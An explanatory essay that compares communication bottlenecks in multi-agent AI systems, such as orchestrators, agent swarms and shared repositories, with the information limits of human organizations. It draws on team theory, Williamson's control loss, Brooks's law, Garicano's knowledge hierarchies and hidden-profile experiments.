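# Communication bottlenecks in multi-agent AI systems and the comparison with human organizations

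## Why compare a group of AI agents with a company?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that work on one task and share their findings, usually as written text. Engineers use these systems for programming, planning and research, and often describe them in company terms such as managers, workers and reports. A familiar weakness of companies is that people in them pass on only a small part of what they know. This raises the question of whether groups of AI programs have the same weakness, and whether it will persist as the technology improves.

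A user might ask such a system why bus ridership has fallen in five cities. A lead agent, or orchestrator, divides the question by city and starts five copies of itself, called workers. Each worker searches for council minutes, timetables and news stories about its city and writes a short report, and the orchestrator combines the five reports into an answer. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives typical sizes for this design. A worker may go through tens of thousands of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If each worker goes through 40,000 tokens and returns 1,500, the orchestrator receives 7,500 tokens out of 200,000, or less than 4 percent.

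Most of the other 96 percent is useless. But suppose two of the cities changed ticket machine suppliers in the same spring. Within each city the change looks like a minor detail, so both workers leave it out of their reports. A reader with both sets of documents might have noticed the coincidence, but no agent in this system ever has both facts, and the orchestrator has no reason to ask about something that no report mentions.

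The workers run the same model as the orchestrator, but they do not share a memory. At any given moment, a model draws on its context, a stretch of text limited in length by the context window. While the model processes this text, it computes internal states, long lists of numbers that represent each token in light of the preceding ones. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer also computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. The model compares each new token with the keys of earlier ones, and the closer the match, the more of the corresponding value it takes in. The stored keys and values make up the KV cache. Each worker has its own context and KV cache, and when it finishes, it normally sends the orchestrator only the text of its report.

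An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, uses a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and continues. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt by this loop. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and links to other agents. In the bus example, the scaffold starts the five workers and delivers their reports.

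Within one context, a model can relate any token to any other, which gives roughly n² pairs for n tokens, as Anthropic notes. If k agents each take an equal share of the text, each has (n/k)² pairs, and together they have n²/k. Five workers therefore keep a fifth of the pairs. The missing four fifths are those that link one city with another, and the workers' reports restore a few of them. However, models recall information less accurately as the context grows, an effect that engineers call context rot. This is one reason to give workers separate contexts.

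### The argument and where it came from

The reasoning that connects agents with companies has three steps:

1. Companies often fail to act as one mind, partly because their members share little of what they know.
2. The parts of a single neural network exchange far more than colleagues do, so companies may be a poor guide to how a trained network behaves.
3. A system of many agents that write to one another has narrow channels again, so the comparison with companies may regain some of its force.

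The claims about companies and networks are older than language-model agents. In the early 2010s, people who worried about AI were arguing over whether large companies are superintelligences, meaning minds that outperform humans at nearly everything. Those who thought so pointed out that economists routinely model firms as having preferences and that firms achieve things no individual could. Firms also spend money to become smarter by hiring analysts, buying computers and funding AI research. If such minds have existed for generations, a very capable machine would be less new than it seems.

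One reply treated the organization as a mind whose modules are people. Each person is far more capable than a brain region, so the organization does very well on work that splits into independent pieces. Communication between people is slow. A colleague's answer can take hours, and by one rough estimate speech and reading carry at most 60 bits a second, compared with about ten million for the optic nerve. Armies and emergency services cut the delay to seconds, but only for a limited range of tasks.

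Raw bit counts exaggerate the difference. Two engineers with the same training can convey a great deal in a short sentence because each already knows most of what it refers to. Much of what the eye transmits, meanwhile, is detail that the brain soon discards. Defenders of the company-as-mind view also objected that a modern firm moves much of its information without conversation. A retail chain, for example, records purchases through loyalty cards and uses software to search the records for patterns that help it set prices and stock shelves. The data helps only as far as the software can find the patterns that matter.

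In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separates tasks by how well they can be divided among people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because many people can work on different parts at once. The board game Go cannot be divided this way. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have played Go only about as well as its strongest player. In chess, the champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a team of people from around the world. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

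The entry then lists advantages that a powerful AI would have over a company. It could handle problems that require "one BIG brain using high internal bandwidth", where a company would have to hire more people and get them to talk to each other. It could also add "perfectly cooperative and coordinated copies of itself" as more computing power became available. These two advantages describe different kinds of system. The big brain is an integrated system, whose parts share internal states and train together. The copies form a collective, and each would have to find out from the others what they had learned. Yudkowsky asserts that the copies would coordinate perfectly but offers no mechanism, and the two workers who left out the ticket machines show that copies can fail to coordinate.

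Narrow channels are only part of the reason why companies fall short of one great mind. Suppose the members of a group never talk, each proposes one idea, and the group adopts the best. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of ten ideas lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.51, and the best of a thousand 3.24. Going from a hundred people to a thousand therefore adds only 0.73 standard deviations. Even this overstates the gain, because the calculation assumes that people's ideas vary independently and that somebody at the top can recognize the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with a decisive move that looked like a mistake to expert commentators. A committee of strong human players would probably have rejected that move, however well its members communicated.

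AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective kind, but they cannot write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. A reader commenting on the article is more hopeful about groups. The reader distinguishes minds that merely run in parallel from minds whose work is organized, and suggests that human-level minds, organized cleverly enough, might imitate a greater one. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence of how far this could go.

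A neural network avoids much of the communication trouble that companies have. In a transformer, each layer passes the next a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token, and attention mixes information across the whole context. Layers don't have to reduce their results to a few findings, as an employee writing a memo does. Training also adjusts all the layers together to improve the same measure of performance. The slowness and infighting of big companies are therefore little reason to expect the same from a bigger network. This removes an argument by analogy, but it doesn't show that the network will behave coherently or even use the information available to it. With context rot, for example, a model misses information that is in its context.

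### Narrow channels return

Agents that divide up work have to report to each other, much as employees write memos. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that a single agent keeps one memory, in which every step of its reasoning has access to everything before it, whereas several agents must compress the overall picture into messages. According to *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), the loss of information compounds when reports pass through several layers. If each layer passes on half of the relevant facts, an eighth survive three layers.

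The theory in that paper depends on how much one agent improves with more computation, how much usable information survives a message of limited length, and how strongly the agents' failures coincide. It does not depend on language, so one could in principle ask the same questions about an office. The answers would differ. Coinciding failures may be a bigger problem for copies of one model than for a varied staff, because the copies have the same training and are likely to share its blind spots.

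Some researchers now make this comparison explicitly. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) likens the move from one agent to many to the growth of a sole proprietorship into a corporate hierarchy, and treats the effort of coordinating agents as an internal transaction cost, a term from the economic theory of the firm. *OrgAgent* (2026) describes a system organized like a company, with layers for governance, execution and compliance. On three reasoning tests, it often balanced performance and token use better than a flat group of agents or a single agent did. This result suggests that a company's structure can be a useful design for agents, but it doesn't show whether agents fail for the same reasons as companies.

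An experiment in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) bears more directly on the comparison because nobody assigned a manager. Four agents, all copies of the model Qwen3.8-27B, had to pool scattered facts to answer a question. Each agent could read one message or give that reading allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowance to read every fact, and it then answered like an agent that had all the facts from the start. Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points over groups without such transfers. When a cap stopped any agent from reading everything, the agents relayed facts instead, mostly through two-level trees. The agents had always been able to answer the question but had lacked a way to get the facts into one context. The structures that solved this look much like a head office and its middle managers.

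AI agents have some advantages that companies lack. An orchestrator can start a new worker in moments, and the worker begins with everything the model learned in training. It can read a long file far faster than a person can. The scaffold can also keep a worker's full notes for the orchestrator to check when a summary lacks detail, whereas few executives have time to read their staff's notes. These advantages widen the communication channel between agents, but it remains much narrower than the channels inside a neural network.

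### Information, capability and goals

People who compare groups of AI agents with companies tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether information is missing, whether the group performs worse, and whether its members want different things. Answering one does little to answer the others.

In the bus example, 192,500 tokens never reach the orchestrator. This does no harm if ridership fell for purely local reasons, because five good summaries are then enough, and the workers can cover more documents than would fit in one context. Anthropic reports that this design did substantially better than single agents on complex research tasks. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and groups the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. They found that the groups' results ranged from 81 percent better than a single agent's on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts,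 to 70 percent worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. The agents in a group had separate contexts in both cases, but the planning tasks depended more on combining information across those contexts.

Performance can also drop even when the relevant facts get through. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) identifies four places where a pair of agents may go wrong: reasoning, access to the facts, communication, and verification, where the receiver accepts a wrong answer. A single agent can solve every task in the study, so a lower score for the pair suggests a problem with coordination rather than a task that is too hard. These failures also need different remedies. Letting agents exchange more information helps when one has a fact that the other needs, but it doesn't help an agent that believes a false report.

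The comparison is weakest on goals. Arbital's example of a company failing to pursue its own interest is an executive who passes up a profit for fear of personal legal liability. This failure comes from the executive's personal interests rather than from miscommunication, and copies of one model that receive the same instructions have no obvious counterpart to those interests. The older debate about superintelligent companies also considered whether copies of a digitized human mind would cooperate. Some expected them to because they would have the same aims. Others thought the copies would begin to differ as soon as they ran on separate machines, and would soon find working together hardly easier than strangers do. Language-model agents fit neither picture well, since their weights, the numbers set by training, stay identical while their contexts diverge.

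Poor communication can also look like a conflict of aims. The orchestrator might ask a worker to explain the fall in ridership without mentioning that the user wants to know which routes to restore. The worker then researches the history of fuel prices and appears to have its own agenda. One more sentence in the instructions would fix this, but it would not help if the worker's training had given it a different aim.

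## Why does communication limit human organizations?

The members of a group can all want the same thing and still decide badly, because each of them knows only some of the facts. In economics, a team is a group whose members share one goal and the same beliefs about what is likely, but observe different facts and control different decisions. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Marschak chose to study teams first because they are a particularly simple form of organization. He and Radner developed the full theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Before observing any facts, team members agree on a rule for each member that specifies what to do for anything that member might observe.

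The model in Arrow's *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982) can easily be reduced to two managers. Suppose one workshop of a company makes bicycle frames and another makes sets of wheels. A bicycle needs one of each and earns the company $100. A frame or a set of wheels sold separately earns $30. Each morning, each workshop learns whether it can make 10 or 30 items that day. The two figures are equally likely, and one workshop's figure is independent of the other's. Each manager must then decide how many items to send for assembly without knowing the other's figure, and unmatched items sent for assembly go to waste.

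Someone who knew both figures would send the smaller number from each workshop and sell the rest separately. The managers can't do this, so they need a fixed rule:

| Items available | Chance | Full knowledge | Each sends 10 | Each sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1/4 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 and 30, either way round | 1/2 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| 30 and 30 | 1/4 | $3,000 | $2,200 | $3,000 |
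| Average | | $1,800 | $1,600 | $1,500 |

The cautious rule is the best one available. If both managers agree to send one more item whenever they have it, the company gains $100 on the quarter of days when both have it, an average of $25 a day. But each manager gives up a $30 sale on half of all days, so together they lose an average of $30 a day. The company earns $200 a day less than it would with full knowledge, even though neither manager is selfish, careless or mistaken.

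In general, let s be the state of the world, u the team's payoff, a the members' actions, yᵢ what member i observes and δᵢ that member's rule. The loss is then

L = E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − max_δ E[u(δ₁(y₁), …, δₙ(yₙ), s)].

The left-hand term is the average payoff of a decision-maker who knows everything. The right-hand term is the average payoff under the best rules the team can choose in advance.

Communication reduces the loss, though not always in proportion to the number of messages. If the frame manager can tell the wheel manager his figure but hears nothing back, he does best to send everything and let her match it as far as she can. This raises the average by $50, to $1,650. If she can also tell him her figure first, the average rises to $1,800, which is $200 more than with no communication.

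A short exchange can sometimes work nearly as well as sharing all the information. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) studied a manager who divides a scarce resource among several enterprises. They treated each manager as a computer that an engineer programs, with limited capacity for messages. In one version, the resource manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with the amount it wants. As the number of enterprises grew, the percentage loss compared with sending the resource manager every detail of every enterprise's production fell toward zero.

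That result assumes that the production functions have a convenient form and that everyone knows in advance which number to send. Prices don't always carry enough information for coordination. In *Coordination of Economic Activity*, Reiter (1999) constructed an example of just-in-time production in which selfless managers fail to coordinate through prices but succeed with messages addressed to one another. When he changed only the demand for the final products, prices also worked, but coordinating through them required conveying more information.

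### Channels, delay and layers

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, partly because newcomers need training and partly because everyone has more people to talk to. A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and 80 people form 3,160. If each pair needs to talk for half an hour a week, each person spends four and a half hours talking in the group of ten and 39.5 hours in the group of 80, which leaves almost no time for programming in a 40-hour week.

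In the worst case, every part of the work affects every other part, so everyone has to coordinate with everyone else. Brooks favored small teams built around one chief programmer, an idea he took from his colleague Harlan Mills. If 200 people work in teams of ten and only the 20 chiefs coordinate the design, they have 190 channels among them instead of 19,900 for the whole staff. A strict hierarchy reduces the number even further. When everyone except the person at the top reports to a single boss, 80 people need only 79 links.

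With fewer links, a message passes through more people, which takes time even if every manager is perfectly accurate. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) represents managers as processors of limited capacity and relates their number to the delay before a decision. Suppose they have to add up 40 sales figures, and reading and adding one number takes a minute. One manager needs 40 minutes. Eight managers can add five figures each in five minutes and then combine their subtotals in pairs, which takes three more. Forty managers would still need seven minutes, because they would spend one minute reading the figures and six combining them.

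Addition suits a hierarchy unusually well because a subtotal contains everything the next manager needs, whereas most reports leave out something useful. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which each person copied the previous person's drawing. After 18 copies, an owl had become a recognizable cat. Williamson argued that instructions and reports deteriorate similarly as they pass through a firm, and that this cumulative "control loss" limits how large the firm can grow.

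In his model, a firm has n levels and each manager has s subordinates. A fraction α of a subordinate's work serves the superior's aims. Output is

Q = θ(αs)ⁿ⁻¹,

where θ is the output of one worker whose efforts are fully on target. The share that survives from top to bottom is αⁿ⁻¹. With six levels there are five steps, and if α is 0.9, the share is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With five subordinates per manager, this firm has 3,125 workers at the bottom, who produce as much as 1,845 would without any loss.

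Each new level multiplies the workforce by five but reduces what each worker contributes by a tenth. Suppose a worker costs $70 a day, including a share of the managers' pay, and would produce $100 worth of goods if nothing went wrong. With four levels, there are three steps between top and bottom, so the worker produces about $73 worth and the firm makes money. Adding a fifth level lowers this to about $66, and the firm loses money on every worker.

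The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it: with 0.95, about 77 percent would remain after five steps. The formula also leaves out correction, such as when an executive skips several steps by visiting the shop floor or reading an original document. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates firms with three to eleven levels to compare other remedies, including mentoring and a second hierarchy alongside the first.

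### Deciding what has to travel

Organizations also reduce the number of messages by having workers solve most problems themselves. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano modeled a firm whose workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to experts. The experts' time is scarce, and each question uses some of it, even when the expert doesn't know the answer.

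Suppose a worker meets ten problems a day, solves eight and sends two to an expert. If the expert spends 15 minutes on each question, an eight-hour day is enough for 32 questions, or 16 workers. The expert could support 32 workers if each question took half as long, or if the workers were trained to solve nine problems out of ten. However, when asking takes less time, the firm can let workers learn less and ask more, whereas easier learning makes them more independent.

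Managers used this approach long before anyone modeled it. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, said in 1924 that routine details never reached him and that he worked on exceptions (quoted in Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025, *Transformative AI and Firms*). Early empirical studies support many of the theory's main implications, according to Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*.

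The arrangement works only if workers can tell which problems they can't solve. In the bus example, neither worker had faced a difficult problem, because the difficulty was in a connection between their cities.

Herbert Simon's essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) explains when such connections matter little. Simon imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. Over a few minutes, one can predict the temperatures in a room without considering the other rooms. Over a longer period, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

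Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each unit and weakly between units. An organization whose work has this structure can put the people who affect each other most in the same unit and let the units exchange occasional summaries. For example, ten people in two teams of five have 45 possible channels, 20 within the teams and 25 between them. If a channel between teams needs only a tenth as much attention as one within a team, the total load falls by half.

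But somebody has to draw the boundaries before the work starts, and that person may not know where the strong interactions are. In the bus example, dividing by city separated two facts that belonged together.

### Why meetings don't solve the problem

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether people could avoid these losses by sitting down together and talking in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C had four of each. When every member read all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose A.

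In another condition, the experimenters spread the same facts among the members. Each student saw all four of A's weaknesses but only two of its strengths, and all four of B's strengths but only one weakness. Together, the four members still had all the facts they needed to see that A was better. Only 24 percent of these groups chose A, and 71 percent chose B. Before the discussion, 25 percent of the students had preferred A and 61 percent B, so talking mostly strengthened the wrong impression. Disagreement didn't help either, since just 12 percent of the groups chose A when the facts led some members to initially favor B and others C.

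Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and researchers now give similar tasks to AI agents. Stasser and Titus later showed that simple probability is part of the explanation. If each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, and m members know it, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up 76 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one knows. The discussion therefore favors what everyone already knows, even if nobody is trying to win an argument. People's attachment to their first opinion can make the bias worse.

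Groups still did better than individuals in most of the experiments collected in AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*. In a 1932 study by Marjorie Shaw, groups of four solved logic and word problems far more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them. In another study, pairs and groups of four both beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs. All members could see the same problem in these puzzles, so they could check each other's ideas without first finding out what the others knew.

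### Why firms stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase approached the limits of organizations by asking why they exist at all. If prices can coordinate strangers, people could in principle use the market to buy every hour of work and every component they need. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase answered that using the market is costly because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate contracts. Within a firm, a manager can tell an employee what to do next.

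Managing has costs too, and Coase expected them to rise as a firm takes on more. Managers find it harder to put each resource where it is most useful, especially when the firm's activities are varied or far apart. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as arranging it through the market or leaving it to another firm. Coase thought that the telephone and the telegraph would tend to make firms larger by making it cheaper to manage at a distance. He also recognized that an invention can make markets cheaper to use, in which case firms could grow or shrink.

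This account is hard to refute until someone specifies what makes the costs rise. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, says that the approach began as a tautology, and cites Coase's wry definition of one as "a proposition that is clearly right". Control loss is one proposed explanation of why each added layer costs more than the last.

### Information problems and incentive problems

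Poor communication alone caused the losses described so far, but real employees also have their own interests. Suppose the frame manager earns a bonus on frames that the company sells separately and nothing on bicycles. On a day when he has 30 frames, he may say that he has 10. A better telephone line would not help, because he can already report the true number and prefers not to.

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) distinguishes a team, which has no incentive problem because all its members pursue the same goal, from a company whose managers care about the results of their own units. In such a company, a manager may gain by sending false information to the head office. Groves looked for pay rules that would make these managers behave like a team. His solution, roughly, is to reward each manager for the effect of his reports on the other units as well as on his own, so that a manager whose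 lie harms the company also loses by it. The head office doesn't need to know whether any particular report is true. But the result assumes that the units affect each other only through the head office's decisions, which is a strong restriction for a firm whose divisions work closely together.

The two kinds of problem make each other worse. A leader who sees little of what employees do has trouble rewarding the right behavior, and employees who fear the consequences of bad news have a reason to report less of it. Williamson's α combines both problems. A subordinate's work may miss the superior's aims because he misunderstood the instructions or because he avoided effort. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) models supervision. In its model, the number of levels doesn't limit the firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring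 them, but it may if they can. This answers the part of Williamson's argument about effort, but secret monitoring doesn't restore a fact that an honest manager left out of a summary.

Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, a survey by Thomas Marschak, starts with members who follow their instructions like "well-programmed robots" and only later makes them self-interested. Even the robots face a design problem, because gathering all information in one place is wasteful and sending too little leads to poor decisions. His division is a useful way to sort the limits of human organizations:

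| Limit | What any separate decision-makers would face | What human traits add |
|---|---|---|
| Different information | A loss when the best action depends on facts that others hold | Slow speech and reading, which make messages expensive |
| Number of channels | Up to n(n−1)/2 pairs when all parts of the work interact | Long training for each newcomer |
| Loss across levels | Compounding omissions when each level shortens reports and nobody checks the originals | Faulty memory, fear of giving bad news, avoidance of effort |
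| Scarce experts | Limited time to answer questions | Years of learning, and skills that are hard to explain |
| Unshared facts in meetings | Fewer chances for a fact to come up when fewer members hold it | Loyalty to first opinions and a wish to agree |

Near-decomposability isn't in the table because it is a property of the task, not of whoever does it. A task whose parts depend strongly on each other is hard to divide among people or machines.

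The row on experts shows the largest difference between AI systems and companies. Chatterji and colleagues point out that a senior lawyer's instinct for difficult cases stays with that lawyer, since nobody can write it down in full. A trained model's knowledge is in its weights, which engineers can copy in moments, even if no one can explain what they contain. A firm of identical copies would therefore have little reason to ration access to its best expert in the way Garicano described. But the copies would still have to share what each had read since starting work.

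## How do AI agents divide work and pass information?

AI agents share what they learn during a task in two main ways. In some systems, one agent assigns work to the others and collects their reports. In others, the agents work as peers and leave information where the rest can find it.

### From a question to an answer

Research, a feature Anthropic added to its Claude assistant in 2025, uses an orchestrator and workers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the steps Research follows, and the question about bus ridership in five cities can illustrate each one in turn.

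The orchestrator starts with the user's question, instructions from Anthropic's engineers and descriptions of its tools. It plans an approach and saves the plan outside its context, because the scaffold cuts text once the context passes 200,000 tokens and might cut the plan. The orchestrator has to divide the work before it has read any of the council minutes.

It could divide the work by city or by cause. If it divided by cause, one worker would look at fares in all five cities, another at timetables and a third at equipment. The worker on equipment would read about both new ticket machines and might notice that they arrived in the same spring. But no worker would read about both fares and timetables, so a link between a fare rise and a cut in evening buses in one city would be harder to see. However the work is divided, some related facts will end up in different workers' contexts.

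Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises engineers to divide work by the information each agent needs rather than by type of work. For example, an agent that writes a piece of software should also write its tests, because it already has the reasons for each choice in its context. In one experiment, separate agents handled planning, programming, testing and reviewing, and they used more tokens for coordination than for the work itself. A separate agent can still run a finished set of tests, since this requires little information about how the software was written. The advice is harder to follow in research, where the purpose is often to find out which facts are related.

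The orchestrator then writes a brief for each worker. Anthropic says a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries (quoted in Willison, 2025). Early briefs were too short. When the orchestrator told its workers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

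The brief contains nearly all the information a worker has about the job. The worker's context also holds standing instructions and tool descriptions, but usually not the orchestrator's reasoning or the other workers' briefs. An orchestrator could provide this missing information by forking, which means starting each worker with a copy of the orchestrator's context. Each worker would then have all of that text in its context as it works, including the parts unrelated to its city.

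Each worker searches, reads the results, considers what is missing and searches again. Its context fills with web pages, false starts and its own reasoning, none of which reaches the other workers. In the version Anthropic described in 2025, the orchestrator waited for a whole batch of workers to finish and couldn't redirect them in the meantime. The workers couldn't coordinate with each other either. If one worker discovered in its first minute that a new law had changed how all five cities count passengers, the other four would keep comparing figures that no longer matched.

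When a worker finishes, it condenses its findings into a report. This is harmless if someone can specify in advance what matters. For example, an agent helping a customer with a faulty product may need an order's status. Anthropic describes a worker that reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns the 50 to 100 that the other agent needs. In the bus example, the worker has to guess what the orchestrator needs. It will probably report that fares rose by 12 percent. It is less likely to report that it looked for a strike and found none, or that the city bought new ticket machines.

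Workers can also save their full output to a file and send the orchestrator a reference to it. This keeps tables and code from losing detail as successive agents restate them, but the orchestrator still needs a reason to open the file.

The orchestrator now has its plan, the briefs and five reports. It can write the answer or start more workers, and a second round is its best chance to recover something the first round left out. If three reports mention a sharp fall in April, it can send a worker to find out what else happened that month. At the end, a citation agent goes back through the source documents to find the passages that support each claim. Its task doesn't include looking for new connections.

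On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. If this is a relative gain, the system would score 76 where a single agent scored 40. One task asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The workers could divide up the companies because each board could be looked up independently. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer.

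Single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) converts these figures to 3.75 times as many tokens for a multi-agent system as for a single agent. Anthropic's later guide gives a range of 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Much of the 90.2 percent gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work, and only comparisons at equal token use can separate the two effects.

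### Working as peers

Workers that report only to an orchestrator can share information only through it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a system that reviews new code. One worker finds a flaw in how users log in that is relevant to another worker's review of the program's overall structure. The orchestrator has to recognize the connection and pass the finding on. Important details are often lost after several such handoffs.

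The same guide describes three designs that rely less on a central agent. In the bus example, they would offer different routes for the news about the first city's ticket machines:

| Design | How work and information move | When the agent researching the second city would learn the news |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and workers | The orchestrator assigns tasks and receives reports | If the first worker reports it and the orchestrator passes it on |
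| Team with a task queue | Long-lived agents claim tasks from a list and keep their context between tasks | If the same agent happens to take both cities |
| Message bus | Agents publish messages by topic, and a router delivers them to subscribers | If the first agent publishes it and the second subscribes to that topic |
| Shared store | All agents read and write the same files or database | If the first agent writes it down and the second reads the entry |

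Only the team with a task queue can avoid relying on the first agent's judgment about what is worth recording, because one agent could handle both cities and have both sets of documents in its context. If two agents each take a city, they can't easily share what they find while they work.

A message bus suits work that arrives as a stream of events, such as security alerts. One agent sorts the alerts, and a router sends those about suspicious logins to a specialist agent. Engineers can add a new specialist without changing the others. But if the router drops a message, nothing crashes, so people may not notice that an alert went unanswered.

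A shared store has no router to fail, and each finding is available as soon as an agent writes it, but reading the findings takes up context. If 45 agents each write ten notes, each agent has 440 notes by others to read, which makes 19,800 readings in all. As in the problem Brooks described, the total grows with the number of pairs. Agents can search the store instead of reading all of it, but they may miss something that matters. They can also keep replying to each other's notes without making progress, so engineers need a stopping rule, such as a time limit or a number of rounds without new findings.

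### Forty-five agents on a forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of a peer design on a task that is easy to divide. Researchers gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum where they could coordinate. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new.

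For comparison, the researchers ran independent agents and assigned each one a section of code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the results looked very different:

| | Swarm with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Vulnerabilities per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Search area | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned parts of the core directories |

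Much of the difference came from where the agents searched. The independent agents had no instructions to search outside the core directories, where the swarm made roughly half of its findings. The swarm's other findings number about 133, or 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The swarm's rate is still higher by these rounded figures, but 21 findings are too few to show whether the difference would last.

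Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the swarm missed nine that the independent agents found, even though it could search the same directories. Its agents built their own tools and began to specialize in particular kinds of vulnerability, and Anthropic expects such coordination to beat uncoordinated search in the future. The experiment doesn't show how much the forum contributed, because the swarm could also choose where to search and used four times as many tokens. A group of agents with the same freedom and number of tokens but no forum would have been a better comparison. The choice of model also mattered, since a swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 vulnerabilities.

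The task also tolerated mistakes, since an agent that misses a vulnerability does not harm another agent's work. Anthropic observes that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another as a tool, sending a defined request and getting back a defined result. They have more trouble working as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy, and swarms that had to build a game together coordinated much less well.

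### A compiler written through a shared repository

Human programmers coordinate largely through repositories, shared stores that record every change to a program. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini used one in early 2026 to coordinate 16 agents. The agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and it had to be able to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

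The system had no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository software forced the second to choose another. The agent then worked on its own copy of the program, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result and deleted the task file. After that, the scaffold started a new session with an empty context. Besides the task files, the agents could communicate only through the code and the notes they kept with it.

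This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the kernel was one giant task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. As a result, 16 agents got no further than one would have. Carlini solved the problem with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler, GCC, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files built with the agents' compiler, and the agent could narrow it down further. With this test, different agents found different bugs.

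Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed another technique to find them. These pairs are exceptions to the near-decomposability that Simon described, because the files interact strongly even though they are in different units.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could build a Linux kernel for three types of processor, although on one it relied on GCC for an early stage of startup. The agents' code was less efficient than GCC's, and by the end new features often broke old ones.

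Nobody directed the agents while they worked, but Carlini did much of a manager's job. Carlini put most of the effort into tests that let the agents judge their own progress, gave some agents special roles, such as merging duplicate code, improving the compiler's speed or maintaining the documentation, and added automatic checks when agents kept breaking features that had worked. Dividing the kernel was also Carlini's idea. The agents could divide a list of separate problems among themselves, but they needed a person to break one large problem into such a list.

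### One agent over a long time

Because each session began with an empty context, the compiler agents wrote notes for whichever agent came next. The notes described the state of the project, listed the remaining tasks and recorded failed approaches. Over the whole project, the agents took in 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

A single agent on a long job needs similar notes. Kim and colleagues point out that it has one memory, but this is true only until its context is full. The scaffold can then have the agent summarize its work and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction.

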